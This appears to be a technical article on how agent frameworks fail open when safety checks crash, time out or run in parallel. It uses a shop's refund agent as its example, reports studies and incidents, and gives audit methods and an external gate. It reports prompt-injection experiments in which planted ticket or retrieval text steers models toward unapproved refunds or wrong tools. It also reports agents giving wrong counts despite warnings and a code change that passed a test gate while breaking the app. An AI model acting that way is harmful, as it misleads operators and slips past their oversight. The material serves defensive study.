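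CrewAI's `max_execution_time` gives no protection in this example, since the application waits past the limit and the refund goes through anyway. But it does make the outcome easier to check, because the work has finished by the time the error arrives and the payment provider can confirm whether the refund exists. In LangGraph, when the effect happens after the timeout, an application that checks at 30 seconds may correctly find no refund, and the refund then goes through ten seconds later.

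LlamaIndex's clean result may not hold for every kind of step. Khan also cites a user whose LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out. The handler may have kept running because it was doing work that Python couldn't interrupt, such as a blocking call on a thread.

LangGraph has a time limit for a single node, separate from the whole-run deadline in Khan's test. LangChain explains that when the limit passes in the JavaScript version, LangGraph cancels the attempt, discards its state updates and applies the retry policy. By default, that policy retries timeouts. A slow payment from the first attempt may therefore succeed after LangGraph has started another attempt. With the default of three attempts, the shop could pay $240 for an $80 kettle unless the requests share an idempotency key.

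A custom `retryOn` rule can use `isNodeTimeoutError` to exclude timeouts from retries. The optional idle limit, which fires when a node makes no visible progress, needs special care. A node waiting silently for a payment provider looks idle, so the limit is likely to fire when the payment's outcome is most uncertain.

### Thirteen public incidents

Khan also looked for these failures in public bug reports. An initial collection contained eleven reports in which a control for stopping or pausing a run had failed. Khan then ran six searches on each framework's GitHub tracker and found 130 candidates, 72 of them outside LangGraph's main tracker. After reading each thread, Khan added two more direct incidents, both about cancellation.

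Of the thirteen reports, six concern work that repeats after resuming, five concern parallel approval pauses and two concern cancellation. They come from the issue trackers for LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Khan checked each report as of July 2026 and kept related problems and user questions in separate groups. Khan left out the report about `sync` durability because Khan had filed it.

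The list of issues is in Khan's accompanying data, but two LangGraph reports closely match the description of the parallel group. The first, jamesheavey's *ToolNode doesn't collect all interrupts from parallel tool execution*, describes three tools that draw a circle, a square and a triangle. All three ran in parallel inside one node, and each asked for approval. LangGraph recorded only the square tool's question. When jamesheavey answered it, all three tools started again, and the circle tool received the answer meant for the square tool. If the tools had issued refunds of different amounts, approval for a small refund could have released a large one.

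AbhinaavRamesh, in *interrupt() calls in parallel tools generate identical IDs, making multi-interrupt resume impossible*, ran almost the same program. This time LangGraph recorded all three questions but gave them the same ID. The program stored its answers in a dictionary keyed by ID, so each answer replaced the previous one. AbhinaavRamesh found that LangGraph computed the ID from a value that all tools in the same node shared. Khan reports that maintainers closed three bugs together in January 2026, all about matching parallel interrupts.

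The cancellation incidents are closer to the shop's problem. In one, the LlamaIndex handler kept running, and in the other, a LangGraph subgraph didn't stop when Python raised the cancellation exception.

Khan calls another group "adjacent", including development tools that restart a run instead of resuming it. A user describes something similar in *[LangSmith Studio Issue] when resuming from an interrupt inside a subgraph*. A billing agent asked for an order ID, the user typed it and pressed "resume", and the graph returned to the same step. The cause may be the development tool rather than LangGraph.

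Khan treats the thirteen incidents as a lower bound, not a rate. Readers also can't use the count to rank the frameworks. Most of the incidents come from LangGraph, which has the largest public tracker of the six and the most widely used interrupts. None comes from CrewAI, Microsoft Agent Framework or the OpenAI Agents SDK, yet Khan's probes produced cancellation orphans in all three.

The count also does not measure harm, because a report about repeated work counts once whether it involves a duplicate log entry or a duplicate payment.

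## Protections that hold only by accident

Some agents avoid the failures described so far even though nobody designed them to. For example, a refund tool written as a Python coroutine stops when staff cancel the run, but the developer may have written it that way only because the payment library was asynchronous. A safety property is accidental when it depends on a choice someone made for another reason. Changing that choice can remove the protection without raising an error, because nothing in the code records the connection. Similarly, LangGraph raises an error when two writes to one field happen simultaneously, and this happens to stop a disputed refund until a developer adds a reducer to get rid of the error.

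*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) calls a related pattern "incidental safety". Khan modelled six scenarios on public examples for LangGraph and AutoGen, an earlier Microsoft framework, and ran each 100 times with GPT-4o. In five scenarios the agents shared no changeable data, and none of the 500 runs contained a stale read. In the sixth, a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, and 90 of 100 runs contained a stale read. Khan acknowledges that much of this contrast follows from the definition, since a stale read requires shared data that can change. But a developer who adds a shared workspace for convenience may not realise that the old design prevented stale reads.

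### How often models combine calls

A model's usual behavior can also provide accidental protection. In a framework where each step is one model turn, a sibling leak can happen only if the model requests two actions in the same turn, so a model that always requests one action at a time never triggers it.

In a study published in July 2026, Khan measured this habit in five models. Each model attempted ten tasks 100 times each. Five tasks had a single outcome, and five had the form "look up X and then do Y". Every task offered one consequential tool and two read-only tools, and the prompts didn't name the tools or suggest doing anything at the same time. Khan counted the runs in which the model requested the consequential action and a read in the same turn. The test never executed the consequential call.

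Most requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many model providers. For the three models with rates near zero, Khan repeated the test through another route, using newer versions of Gemini and DeepSeek. The percentages below cover only runs in which the model called the consequential tool:

| Model | Route | Both calls in one turn | Highest rate on any task |
|---|---|---|---|
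| GPT-4o | OpenRouter | 14% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenRouter | 4% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenRouter | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 2% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | OpenRouter | Under 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | OpenRouter | Under 1% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Together | 8% | 90% |

The rates varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75 of 100 runs of a cleanup task but never in a transfer task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined them in 34 of 100 runs of the transfer task and in none of the cleanup runs. A developer who tested a transfer agent with GPT-4o would have seen no combined calls, then seen them in about a third of runs after switching to Claude.

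Even finding no cases in 100 runs leaves some doubt. Khan calculates that a model with a true rate of 3% would produce no cases in 100 runs about 5% of the time. When Khan reran GPT-4o on the transfer task, the model combined the calls twice in 100 runs.

### A low rate that came from the serving route

Llama 3.3 70B looked safe through OpenRouter. When Khan ran it through Together, another hosting company, it combined the calls in 8% of usable runs and in 57 of 63 runs on the cleanup task. A company that switched hosts to save money could see the same change without changing its code or model.

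Khan also tested whether the low rates reflected caution about consequential actions by removing the consequential tool, which left only two harmless reads. GPT-4o combined the reads in 12 of 15 trials, but Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama never did in 90 trials. Their low rates through OpenRouter therefore weren't evidence of caution. Khan couldn't fully determine whether the cause was OpenRouter's handling of the tools or a trained tendency to make one call at a time.

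Results from the second routes suggest that the models request one action at a time for different reasons. For Llama, the route is the likely cause. DeepSeek's newer version made no combined calls in 975 runs on the company's own service, so the behavior appears to be typical of that model family.

Llama on Together also invented tool names in 117 of 1,000 runs, which Khan excluded from the rates. If a framework passes unknown names to a catch-all function that tries to carry out the request, a call to a made-up `refund_customer` could bypass a check attached to `issue_refund`. Khan recommends refusing such calls or applying the same checks to the catch-all function.

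A model can also provide protection by doing less than the user asked. In 20 of 100 runs of one cancellation task, Claude looked up the relevant information but answered without cancelling anything. That might prevent a mistake, but an operator can't rely on it as a control.

### Live runs on LangGraph

Khan next connected four models to LangGraph and ran three of the ten tasks, including the cleanup and the transfer. Each model completed 300 runs:

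| Model | Action took effect during the approval pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

The total was 215 leaks in 1,200 runs. Whenever a model combined the calls, the action took effect before anyone could answer the approval question. GPT-4o produced similar results on two other frameworks, with 121 leaks in 300 runs on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 in 300 on LangGraph.js.

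The test graph put the approval question on one branch and the consequential action on another, an arrangement that always leaks. Khan acknowledges that the perfect link between combined calls and leaks is close to what LangGraph's scheduling predicts. Requesting a refund and a lookup together isn't necessarily dangerous, because the OpenAI Agents SDK would still hold a refund marked for approval. The 215 leaks therefore show how often the models' habits failed to protect a badly arranged graph, but they are weak evidence of how often approvals fail in general.

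The habit can also change when someone plants an instruction in text the model reads. In Khan's test with a manipulated support ticket, GPT-4o requested a refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. A low rate on honest requests is therefore weak evidence that the rate will stay low when a customer tries to cause the failure.

### More natural customer-service tasks

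Khan wrote the ten tasks to make combined calls possible, and so also measured how often models combine calls on τ-bench, a public benchmark in which a model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline. GPT-4o and Claude produced 431 turns with tool calls. About one in seven contained several calls, but the vast majority of these were groups of reads. The models usually gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time.

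None of the 71 turns with a consequential call also contained a harmless read. That is reassuring, but the sample is small. If 4% of such turns actually contained both, and the turns were independent, a sample of 71 would still include no mixed turns about one time in 18.

GPT-4o issued calls for two or more consequential actions together in 9 of the 52 turns where it called any, and Claude never did. This is more serious than pairing a refund with a lookup, because a gate on one consequential action doesn't necessarily hold back the other.

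The task seems to matter at least as much as the model. Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each called for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team. GPT-4o requested both actions in the same turn in all 500 runs. Khan chose these jobs because they contained two actions, so they don't represent ordinary work. But it isn't unusual for a task to need more than one consequential action. τ-bench's reference solutions require at least two in 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks. A shop that extends its agent from "refund the customer" to "refund the customer and cancel the replacement" could therefore lose the protection without changing the model.

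The benchmark's standard agent also has an accidental protection, because it keeps only the first tool call in each turn and discards the rest. Khan therefore had to record the model's requests before the agent discarded any. A developer who tested a model with this agent would never see two calls run in the same turn, and could then deploy the model in a framework that runs every call.

### Prompts and bug fixes that bring parallel calls back

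Developers often want more parallel calls because running several tools at once is faster than running them in turn. According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, Claude 4 and later models make parallel calls by default when a request would benefit from several tools. The guide also includes prompts that encourage more parallel calls. A prompt added to speed up order lookups could also affect refunds.

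Sometimes a bug prevents parallel calls. Anthropic explains that Claude becomes less likely to request several tools together if an application returns each tool's result in a separate message instead of putting all the results in one. Correcting the format makes the agent faster, but it can also expose a race between tools that the agent used to call one at a time.

A user of OpenAI's API described a similar effect in the forum thread *Responses API*. With web search or file search enabled, the model stopped calling the user's own functions in parallel. The user reasonably asked OpenAI for a fix because of the added delay and cost. But if an application with a badly placed check had the same problem, restoring parallel calls could make the check fail.

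Strands Agents runs tools concurrently by default, but according to its documentation, they run in sequence when the model happens to return one request at a time. A developer can set this behaviour deliberately by turning off parallel calls at the model provider. Anthropic's `disable_parallel_tool_use` setting limits Claude to one tool call per response in the default mode. This makes the agent slower, but the limit no longer depends on a prompt, a message format or how the model usually responds.

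### Tools that take effect in the wrong order

Some checks depend on one tool finishing before another starts. In LangGraph, a prebuilt component called ToolNode runs the tools that a model requests. LangChain's *ToolNode* specifies that several calls in one message run in parallel, so a later call can take effect before an earlier one even when the model lists them in the right order.

In a separate experiment published in June 2026, Khan tested this on LangGraph 1.2.5. The job had five steps: create a database, update its structure, add reference data, build a search index and open the service to live traffic. Each step depended on the one before. The prompt described the task without asking for parallel work, and each model had 30 turns:

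| Model | Turns with several dependent calls | Turns that took effect out of order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o-mini requested all five steps together in 18 turns, and the steps took effect out of order every time. In some runs, the service opened to traffic before its database existed. In the other 12 turns, it requested two steps, which took effect out of order in four of those turns. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one step at a time, and still did so with a second version of the prompt.

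The models and ToolNode were real, but Khan simulated the tools' effects and the time they took. When every tool took the same time, nothing happened out of order. The figure of 22 turns therefore depends on the delays Khan chose and doesn't estimate how often reordering happens in deployed systems. The experiment shows that ToolNode can reorder real requests from a model, and that Claude's habit prevented this in this task.

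The results may also be out of date. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and Anthropic's guide now uses Claude Opus 5.5 in its examples. Neither of Khan's studies tested that model, so a developer can't assume it will request dependent steps one at a time, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

Developers have run into this problem outside experiments. In *How can I stop a particular tool from being called in parallel in LangGraph?*, a developer using GPT-4o mini had one tool that fetched a database's structure and another that checked and ran a query. The model sometimes called both in parallel.

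### When a faster tool removes the protection

Suppose the shop gives its model a separate `check_refund` tool. If the shop has already refunded the order, the tool places a hold on it. `issue_refund` looks for a hold immediately before paying. The prompt tells the model to call `check_refund` first, but the model requests both tools in one turn and ToolNode starts them together. The shop then installs a faster payment library (the timings are invented):

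| Event | Old library | New library |
|---|---|---|
| `check_refund` places the hold | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| `issue_refund` looks for a hold | 500 ms | 100 ms |
| Outcome | No second refund | The shop pays again |

With the old library, the refund tool was slow enough that the hold was in place before the tool looked for it. After the upgrade, both tools still pass their own tests, and the model makes the same two calls. A slower check would cause the same failure, perhaps because the payment records have grown or the service is busy.

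The conversation record wouldn't show the cause. ToolNode returns results in the order of the requests, whatever order the tools finished in. In Khan's experiment, the record listed results in the correct order in all 33 turns with several calls, including the 24 in which the calls took effect out of order. A developer at the shop would see the hold listed before the payment and might look for a bug in how `issue_refund` reads holds.

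When Khan made ToolNode run calls one at a time, all 33 groups took effect in the right order. For the shop, having `issue_refund` run the check itself is simpler, because the order then no longer depends on the model or on how long each tool takes.

Letta has a safer default. According to Letta's *Parallel Tool Calling*, tools run one after another unless the developer marks each one as safe to run in parallel. Unmarked tools therefore still run one at a time, even if a model starts requesting several together.

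### Retrieval that happened to block planted instructions

Agents often search a collection of documents before acting. *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks* (Lusk, 2025) compared two LlamaIndex tools for searching a collection in which one document contained planted instructions about which tool the agent should choose. `RetrieverTool` passes a document's text directly to the agent, while `QueryEngineTool` summarises it first.

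The planted instructions caused the agent to choose the wrong tool in 50% to 83% of tests with `RetrieverTool`, but the results with `QueryEngineTool` matched the baseline. Lusk calls this "an unintentional defense" and notes that LlamaIndex doesn't document the security difference between the two tools.

Lusk's post doesn't give the number of trials or name the model, which ran locally, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Lusk attributes the difference to the summary diluting the instructions. That is plausible, but another model might copy the instructions into its summary. The post is dated April 2025 but discusses OpenClaw, an agent project that appeared later, so it was probably written in 2026.

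A developer could easily remove this protection while improving the agent. If summaries of the shop's returns policy sometimes left out the refund limit, switching to `RetrieverTool` would give the agent the exact wording and save the time and cost of writing a summary. Nothing about the switch would show the developer that it also makes the agent easier to manipulate.

### What a framework upgrade can change

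Upgrades can change several of these conditions at once. In the forum thread *How to specify sequential tool execution*, mhgrove described moving code to LangChain 1.0 and finding that the model now requested several tools together, which ran concurrently. mhgrove noticed because the second tool needed the first one's output. A refund tool that doesn't use the check's output would keep working, so the shop might not notice the change until it had paid a refund that the check rejected.

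Before version 0.8.0, the OpenAI Agents SDK for Python ran ordinary synchronous tools on the event loop's thread, which also runs the rest of the agent. A synchronous function occupies that thread until it finishes, so two such tools couldn't overlap even if the model requested both in one turn. According to OpenAI, version 0.8.0 moved these tools to worker threads, where they can overlap. The upgrade notes warn about tools that depend on running in a particular thread, but not about tools that must run one at a time. LlamaIndex's *Writing async workflows* says that LlamaIndex Workflows also runs synchronous steps on worker threads.

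Version 0.8.0 also changed the default for tool failures on local MCP servers. Previously, the error ended the run. OpenAI notes that the new default can send the model an error message instead. If the shop's refund check ran on such a server and stopped improper refunds by raising an error, the model could now call `issue_refund` despite the error. To restore the old behaviour, the developer has to set `failure_error_function` to `None`, both for the agent and on any server that has its own handler.

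Version 0.16.0 of the SDK added a way to remove the default limit of ten turns per run, according to release notes republished by NewReleases. The limit also restricts how often a model can retry after a rejected refund, so a developer who removes it to let long tasks finish also removes the restriction on retries.

The same release changed the default model from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 mini for agents that don't specify one. Khan's studies didn't cover either model, so they don't show how the change affects parallel calls. OpenAI's *Models and providers* recommends choosing a model explicitly in production. That prevents an SDK upgrade from replacing the model, but changing the hosting company can still alter how the model calls tools, as happened with Llama.

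## How to audit a framework's defaults

Ordinary tests tend to miss accidental protections because they run the refund check while it is working. In an audit, the developer breaks the check or looks for a way around it, and sees whether a payment goes out. Some audit methods only involve reading code, which covers many defaults quickly. Others involve running the agent, which takes longer but shows what the agent does.

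### Reading documentation and source code

A developer can start by listing, for each safety check, what the framework does after an exception, a timeout or an unreadable reply. The list should also include what runs at the same time as the check, what runs again after a pause, and which version of the framework is installed. Many of these details are in the documentation.

Some behaviour is undocumented, such as what happens to a payment that runs alongside an approval gate. An auditor can work it out from the source code, but has to follow an exception through every function that might catch it. The outcome may depend on a default error handler in another file.

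### What static analysis can find

*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a static analyser called APSIS, which examines a workflow without running it and looks for mistakes in how developers connected the agent's steps. APSIS translates workflows from six frameworks, including LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework, into a common graph that also records how each framework schedules steps and merges their updates. It then searches the graph for twelve patterns, such as a loop with no exit or two parallel writes to a field without a reducer to merge them.

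The patterns come from a study of 861 issue reports across 13 frameworks. About three quarters of the workflow bugs depended on details such as a missing reducer and could not be detected from the shape of the graph alone.

Chen and colleagues tested APSIS on 135 buggy workflows and their corrected versions:

| Method | Buggy versions flagged | Corrected versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own validators | 0% | 0% |
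| CodeQL, a general code analyser | 7% | 3% |
| Three language models acting as judges | 77–88% | 49–67% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

On this test, 91% of APSIS's warnings were correct, but half the workflows had bugs. If only one workflow in twenty had a bug, about 36% of warnings would be correct at the same detection rates. Running APSIS may still be worthwhile, since an analysis takes less than a second.

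APSIS also found 36 previously unknown bugs in open-source projects. Maintainers have fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. Several resemble faults that could defeat the refund check. In SurfSense, two branches met without a join edge, so the next node ran twice. In an NVIDIA project, a fixed edge and a router both fired. In another project, an agent returned its final revision without sending it to the reviewer.

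A clean result from APSIS doesn't rule out a sibling leak, because the approval patterns that Chen and colleagues describe don't cover a payment running alongside the approval question. They cover only two approvals in a row with no routing between them, and a pause before any agent has done work.

Other static tools look for different problems. Khan wrote one that flags code that calls functions with side effects directly instead of through the approved wrapper. It could find a colleague's new direct call to `payments.refund`, but it can't detect calls inside third-party packages or calls to a function chosen at runtime. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner for exposed credentials, excessive permissions and untrusted input that reaches dangerous operations. The scanner found 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities in its benchmark, with six false positives. An agent could pass that scan and still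 pay refunds whenever its safety check crashes.

Missing checks are hard for any of these tools to find. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) explains that a scanner has nothing to match because the condition isn't in the code. Whether a permission check comes before the first side effect may also depend on what happens at run time.

A formal proof could cover more than a scan. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes proving that a framework enforces a safety rule for every action a model could request. It targets PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework, so it establishes nothing about the defaults of larger ones.

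### Lusk's audit of nine frameworks

Lusk used a method called consistency auditing for *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks*. For each security check, Lusk asked whether it existed at every entry point that handled the same data. Lusk then sent inputs directly to the entry points that seemed to lack the check and reproduced each finding at least three times.

In several frameworks, a visual editor or form restricted what a user could build, but the engine underneath accepted requests that broke those restrictions, so anyone who called it directly could avoid them. The most common result was that an agent could reach a company's internal network through a badly configured proxy or an unchecked web address. Lusk also found blocklists that covered some routes to a credential but missed others.

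Lusk filed 18 advisories. The post lists six as accepted and patched, two as closed because maintainers disputed them or called the behaviour intended, and seven as still under disclosure. It doesn't give the status of the other three. Lusk had no findings for CrewAI or IronClaw, an agent framework written in Rust.

How CrewAI fares depends on what is being tested. It got a clean result from Lusk, but in Khan's probes, a CrewAI tool on a worker thread still took effect after someone cancelled the run. These results are compatible because Lusk mainly looked for security checks missing from parallel routes, while Khan tested whether a stop command worked.

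For the shop, a consistency audit starts from the payment provider and works backwards. The developer lists everything that holds the provider's credentials or can call its refund service, including error handlers, nested agents, shell tools and old scripts. Each of these needs to go through the check or lose its access. An audit that started from `check_refund` would find only the routes that already use it.

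### Breaking the refund check on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see how a system responds. *AgentCheck* (2026) has a useful format for this, with twelve types of fault and a pass criterion for each. After a timeout, for example, the agent should acknowledge the problem and not invent a result. AgentCheck puts the faults in the agent's tools, but to audit a safety check, the developer has to put them in the check itself.

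The shop can do this with a scripted model turn that always requests the same refund, and a test payment server that records every request. As in Khan's probes, the developer should define a violation before the run. This test takes the payment records offline:

```python
def test_records_offline(provider, monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr(payment_records, "get", connection_error)
    try:
        run_agent(scripted_refund(order_id="5512", amount=80))
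    except Exception:
        pass               # the run may fail safely
    time.sleep(60)         # allow for late payments
    assert provider.requests == []
```

The wait should last longer than the slowest payment the shop expects, because a payment on a worker thread can arrive after the run has ended.

The developer also needs two control runs, one with a working check and a proper refund, and one with the check removed and an improper refund. The server should record one payment in each run. Without these controls, the test could pass because the agent never reached the payment tool.

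In the table below, a "request" is any refund request that reaches the test server:

| Injected fault | Safe result | Evidence to collect | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment records refuse the connection | The refund waits for staff | Server log and staff queue | No request, and one case marked "check unavailable" |
| The check hangs | The time limit expires and the refund waits | Server log until well past the limit | No request before or after the limit |
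| The check's reply breaks off halfway | The refund waits | Server log | No request |
| The check returns a success status but no verdict | The agent doesn't treat silence as clearance | Server log | No request |
| The check's script is missing or its model name is misspelt | Refunds stop and staff get an alert | Server log and alert channel | No request, and an alert on the first attempt |
| The check takes longer than a payment | The payment waits for the verdict | Times of the verdict and any request | No request for an improper refund, and one after the verdict for a proper refund |
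| Two reviewers disagree, with their verdicts applied in either order | The denial holds | Server logs from both runs | No request in either run |
| Staff wait a minute, then send the text "reject" | The refund never goes out | Server log from the question onwards | No request before or after the answer |
| The program crashes after a proper refund succeeds, then resumes | The customer gets one refund | The provider's record of completed refunds | Exactly one refund |
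| Staff cancel while the tool is looking up the customer's history | The payment never starts | Server log for another minute | No request |
| An improper refund arrives through a handoff or a payment server | The check still runs | Server log for every route | No request |

The row with no verdict resembles the faults in *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), a study of misleading refusals. The study's fault injector replaces a tool's result with an empty or incomplete reply that still has a success status. The reply raises no exception, so an error handler alone wouldn't catch it.

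Developers should inject these faults into the agent as it runs in production, with the same launch command and time limits. Several of the broken hooks described earlier worked when run by hand. If a hook has a ten-minute limit, testing a hanging check will take more than ten minutes. Shortening the limit only for the test would hide how long customers might wait.

An audit needs evidence from outside the agent. LangGraph's final state can show a refund as blocked after the money has been sent, and a model can't report a payment made on a thread it has no information about. Models can also disregard warnings. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), unguarded agents reported a wrong count in 74% of runs with an injected fault. When a check flagged the problem, the agents noticed but still tended to give a number.

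The main weakness of fault injection, as the same study shows, is that it covers only the faults someone thought of. Wrong answers fell to 1.7% on the six fault types that the study's check could detect. On six others, written after the method was final, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. The shop should therefore ask someone who didn't write the refund check to add faults to the table.

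A pass condition can also measure the wrong thing. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a gate that required coding agents to file a permit and proof of passing tests with each change. One change left the whole app blank but still met every requirement, because the tests had checked only the loading screen. The gate and its test pipeline then hindered reversing the change through the normal process, so Meiklejohn rolled back the app directly on the hosting service.

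The shop should test its emergency route for the same reason. Staff should still be able to pay an urgent refund by hand when the check is offline, and the agent should have no access to that route.

### Repeating the audit after upgrades

Chen and colleagues note that frameworks change how they run workflows between releases, so they tied each test case to a specific version. A developer can do the same by pinning the framework's version and running the fault tests before upgrading.

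Even a small upgrade should trigger the tests, because reading the changelog isn't enough. OpenAI described version 0.13.0 of its Agents SDK as having no breaking changes, but the release fixed a race condition in the component that runs batches of function tools. Such a fix could change which of two tools finishes first. OpenAI's version numbering also allows bug fixes and new features in patch releases.

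An SDK upgrade can also change how the model behaves. In version 0.7.0, the default reasoning effort for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 went from "low" to "none". An agent that relied on the old default could start planning its tool calls differently, even if its developer kept the same model.

After changing the model or the hosting company, the shop also needs live runs, because scripted turns can't show whether the agent's behavior has changed. If the shop sees no improper payments in 300 independent runs, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. If the check itself uses a model, the scripted tests still need repeating, because a new model might add a sentence before its JSON verdict and make the reply unreadable in production.

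### What The Containment Gap measured

Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Containment Gap*, audited LangChain, AutoGPT (an early autonomous agent) and the OpenAI Agents SDK against six principles. Two raters used documentation, source code and published security research to score each framework. "Optional" in this table means that a developer has to configure the feature:

| Principle | LangChain | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
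|---|---|---|---|
| A policy gate stands between the model's plan and the action | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Each session has limits on its tools | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| The framework validates writes to memory | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Checks cover every stage of the agent loop | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Agents verify one another's messages | Absent | Absent | Optional |
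| A monitor watches for unusual behaviour | Optional | Optional | Optional |

None of the 18 scores reached the top grade, which required a feature to work without configuration. The raters agreed well (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81), but agreement doesn't make the criteria suitable for judging how a check fails. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure whether a mechanism is present, not how well it works at run time.

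Under this rubric, a guardrail that was on by default would get the top grade even if it failed open, while a check that a developer added to LangGraph would count only as optional even if it stopped the run when it crashed. The grades also sometimes overstate what a framework has. The OpenAI SDK gets "optional" for verified messages because it has handoffs, although according to the audit these have no cryptographic verification.

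Hossain and colleagues tested behaviour separately, but only on LangChain. Their agent decided welfare claims, and they planted one false policy note in its memory. In the main test, the agent then wrongly denied every eligible applicant in the targeted region. With a validator that rejected the note, it wrongly denied none of them. In another test, all 100 attempts to misuse tools succeeded without a policy gate, and all failed with one.

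These experiments compare having a check with not having one. They don't show what happens if the validator crashes or the gate times out, which is what the shop needs to know.

Under a more complicated benefits policy, GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 90% after the attack, but wrongful denials in the targeted region rose from 25% to 87.5%. An average can hide a serious failure in one group of cases, so the shop should require every row of its fault table to pass.

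Feature surveys have the same limit. *Agentic AI Frameworks* (2025) ranks LangGraph and the OpenAI SDK among the frameworks with the strongest built-in support for guardrails, but in Khan's probes, actions in both could still take effect during an approval pause.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance seems to include little about what an agent should do when a safety check fails. Koch and Wellbrock reviewed AI documents from the US standards agency NIST and the international standards body ISO. They found that the documents describe what organizations should govern and monitor, but don't directly specify where to check an approval threshold or how to block an unsafe tool call. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organizations show a system can fail safely, but a developer still has to decide what that means when the safety check on a refund times out.

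The EU AI Act is more specific about human control. Article 14 requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A "cancel" button that leaves a payment running probably wouldn't meet that requirement. But a shop's refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, and the stop-button requirement doesn't cover what an automatic check should do when it breaks. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a proposal for governing agents, argues that the Act provides no runtime enforcement for agents in live environments.

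OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, addresses the fault more directly in its 2025 list of web application risks. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists the category as "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". According to Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, a guide from a login-software company, the category is new and includes failing open.

OWASP also has a security standard for AI systems. In its chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, OWASP asks developers to limit loops and costs and to "halt safely on runaway behavior". These measures would help with an agent that issues hundreds of refunds, but they may miss a single normal-looking refund that a broken check lets through.

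The UK AI Security Institute tests AI systems and publishes research, but it isn't a regulator and can't require developers to fail closed.

### Who is responsible for an intended default

LangGraph's maintainers closed one of Lusk's findings as "by design". Lusk disagreed at first but came to understand their reasoning, and considers that position legitimate when the behaviour is documented.

That seems a reasonable test. OpenAI documented that input guardrails run alongside the agent, so a developer could learn about the race before deploying. But the documentation describes the whole run as pausing, so developers had no fair warning of the sibling leak, even if maintainers intended it. Khan points out that the outcome for the operator is the same either way.

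Maintainers know how their scheduler works, so they are best placed to document it. They are also responsible for their examples, and APSIS found bugs in some of these that developers could copy into production. The shop knows which of its actions it can't undo, so it has to choose how each check should fail and test that choice, even when the framework's default is well documented.

Hossain and colleagues argue that optional safeguards leave a predictable gap, especially for developers without security expertise, and want frameworks themselves to refuse any tool that a session hasn't declared. A framework could also require developers to choose, before the agent starts, whether a broken check fails open or closed. The OpenAI SDK already does something similar when it rejects a time limit on a synchronous tool it can't stop.

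A failing test is a good way for the shop to report an undocumented default. Lusk gave maintainers test programs they could run, and the developers of OpenClaw, another agent framework, accepted and patched three findings within hours. Even if the maintainers say the behaviour is intended, the shop can keep the test to find out if a later release changes it.

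## Enforcing checks outside the framework

The shop can have a separate program approve or reject each refund immediately before the money moves. It then depends less on its framework and on repeating the audit after each upgrade. The framework may still start the refund tool too early or run it twice, but no payment goes out unless the separate program approves it.

### Why the decision belongs next to the payment

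In many of these failures, the check or the reviewer gave the right answer, but the framework's scheduler ran the payment anyway. A check inside the framework runs on the same scheduler, so Khan moves the decision into a wrapper around the tool's external call. The wrapper requests permission from a gate and waits for the answer before sending the payment. A parallel branch or a leftover thread can still call the wrapper at the wrong time, but it can't send the payment without the gate's permission.

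A separate gate has practical advantages over one built into the framework. A company can install its own gate now and keep it through upgrades, whereas a built-in gate has to be added to every framework the company uses and kept in each new release.

### How SoundGate handles a refund

Khan's gate, SoundGate, is a small server written in Rust. A tool's wrapper sends it a message with the run, a key that identifies the side effect, and whether the side effect needs approval. In outline, SoundGate applies these rules:

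```python
def submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if run in cancelled:
        return "refused: cancelled"
    if (run, key) in released:
        return "refused: duplicate"
    if (run, key) in rejected:
        return "refused: rejected"
    if needs_approval or (run, key) in pending:
        pending.add((run, key))
        return "held"
    released.add((run, key))
    return "release"
```

For the $80 kettle refund, this works as follows:

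1. **Submission.** The wrapper submits the refund and SoundGate holds it, whether or not the framework has paused.
2. **Decision.** The application sends the staff's answer to SoundGate. If they approve, SoundGate replies with a release and the payment can go out. If they reject, SoundGate refuses the same refund from then on.
3. **Resumption.** If LangGraph restarts the node after the payment, the wrapper submits the same key again and SoundGate refuses it as a duplicate.
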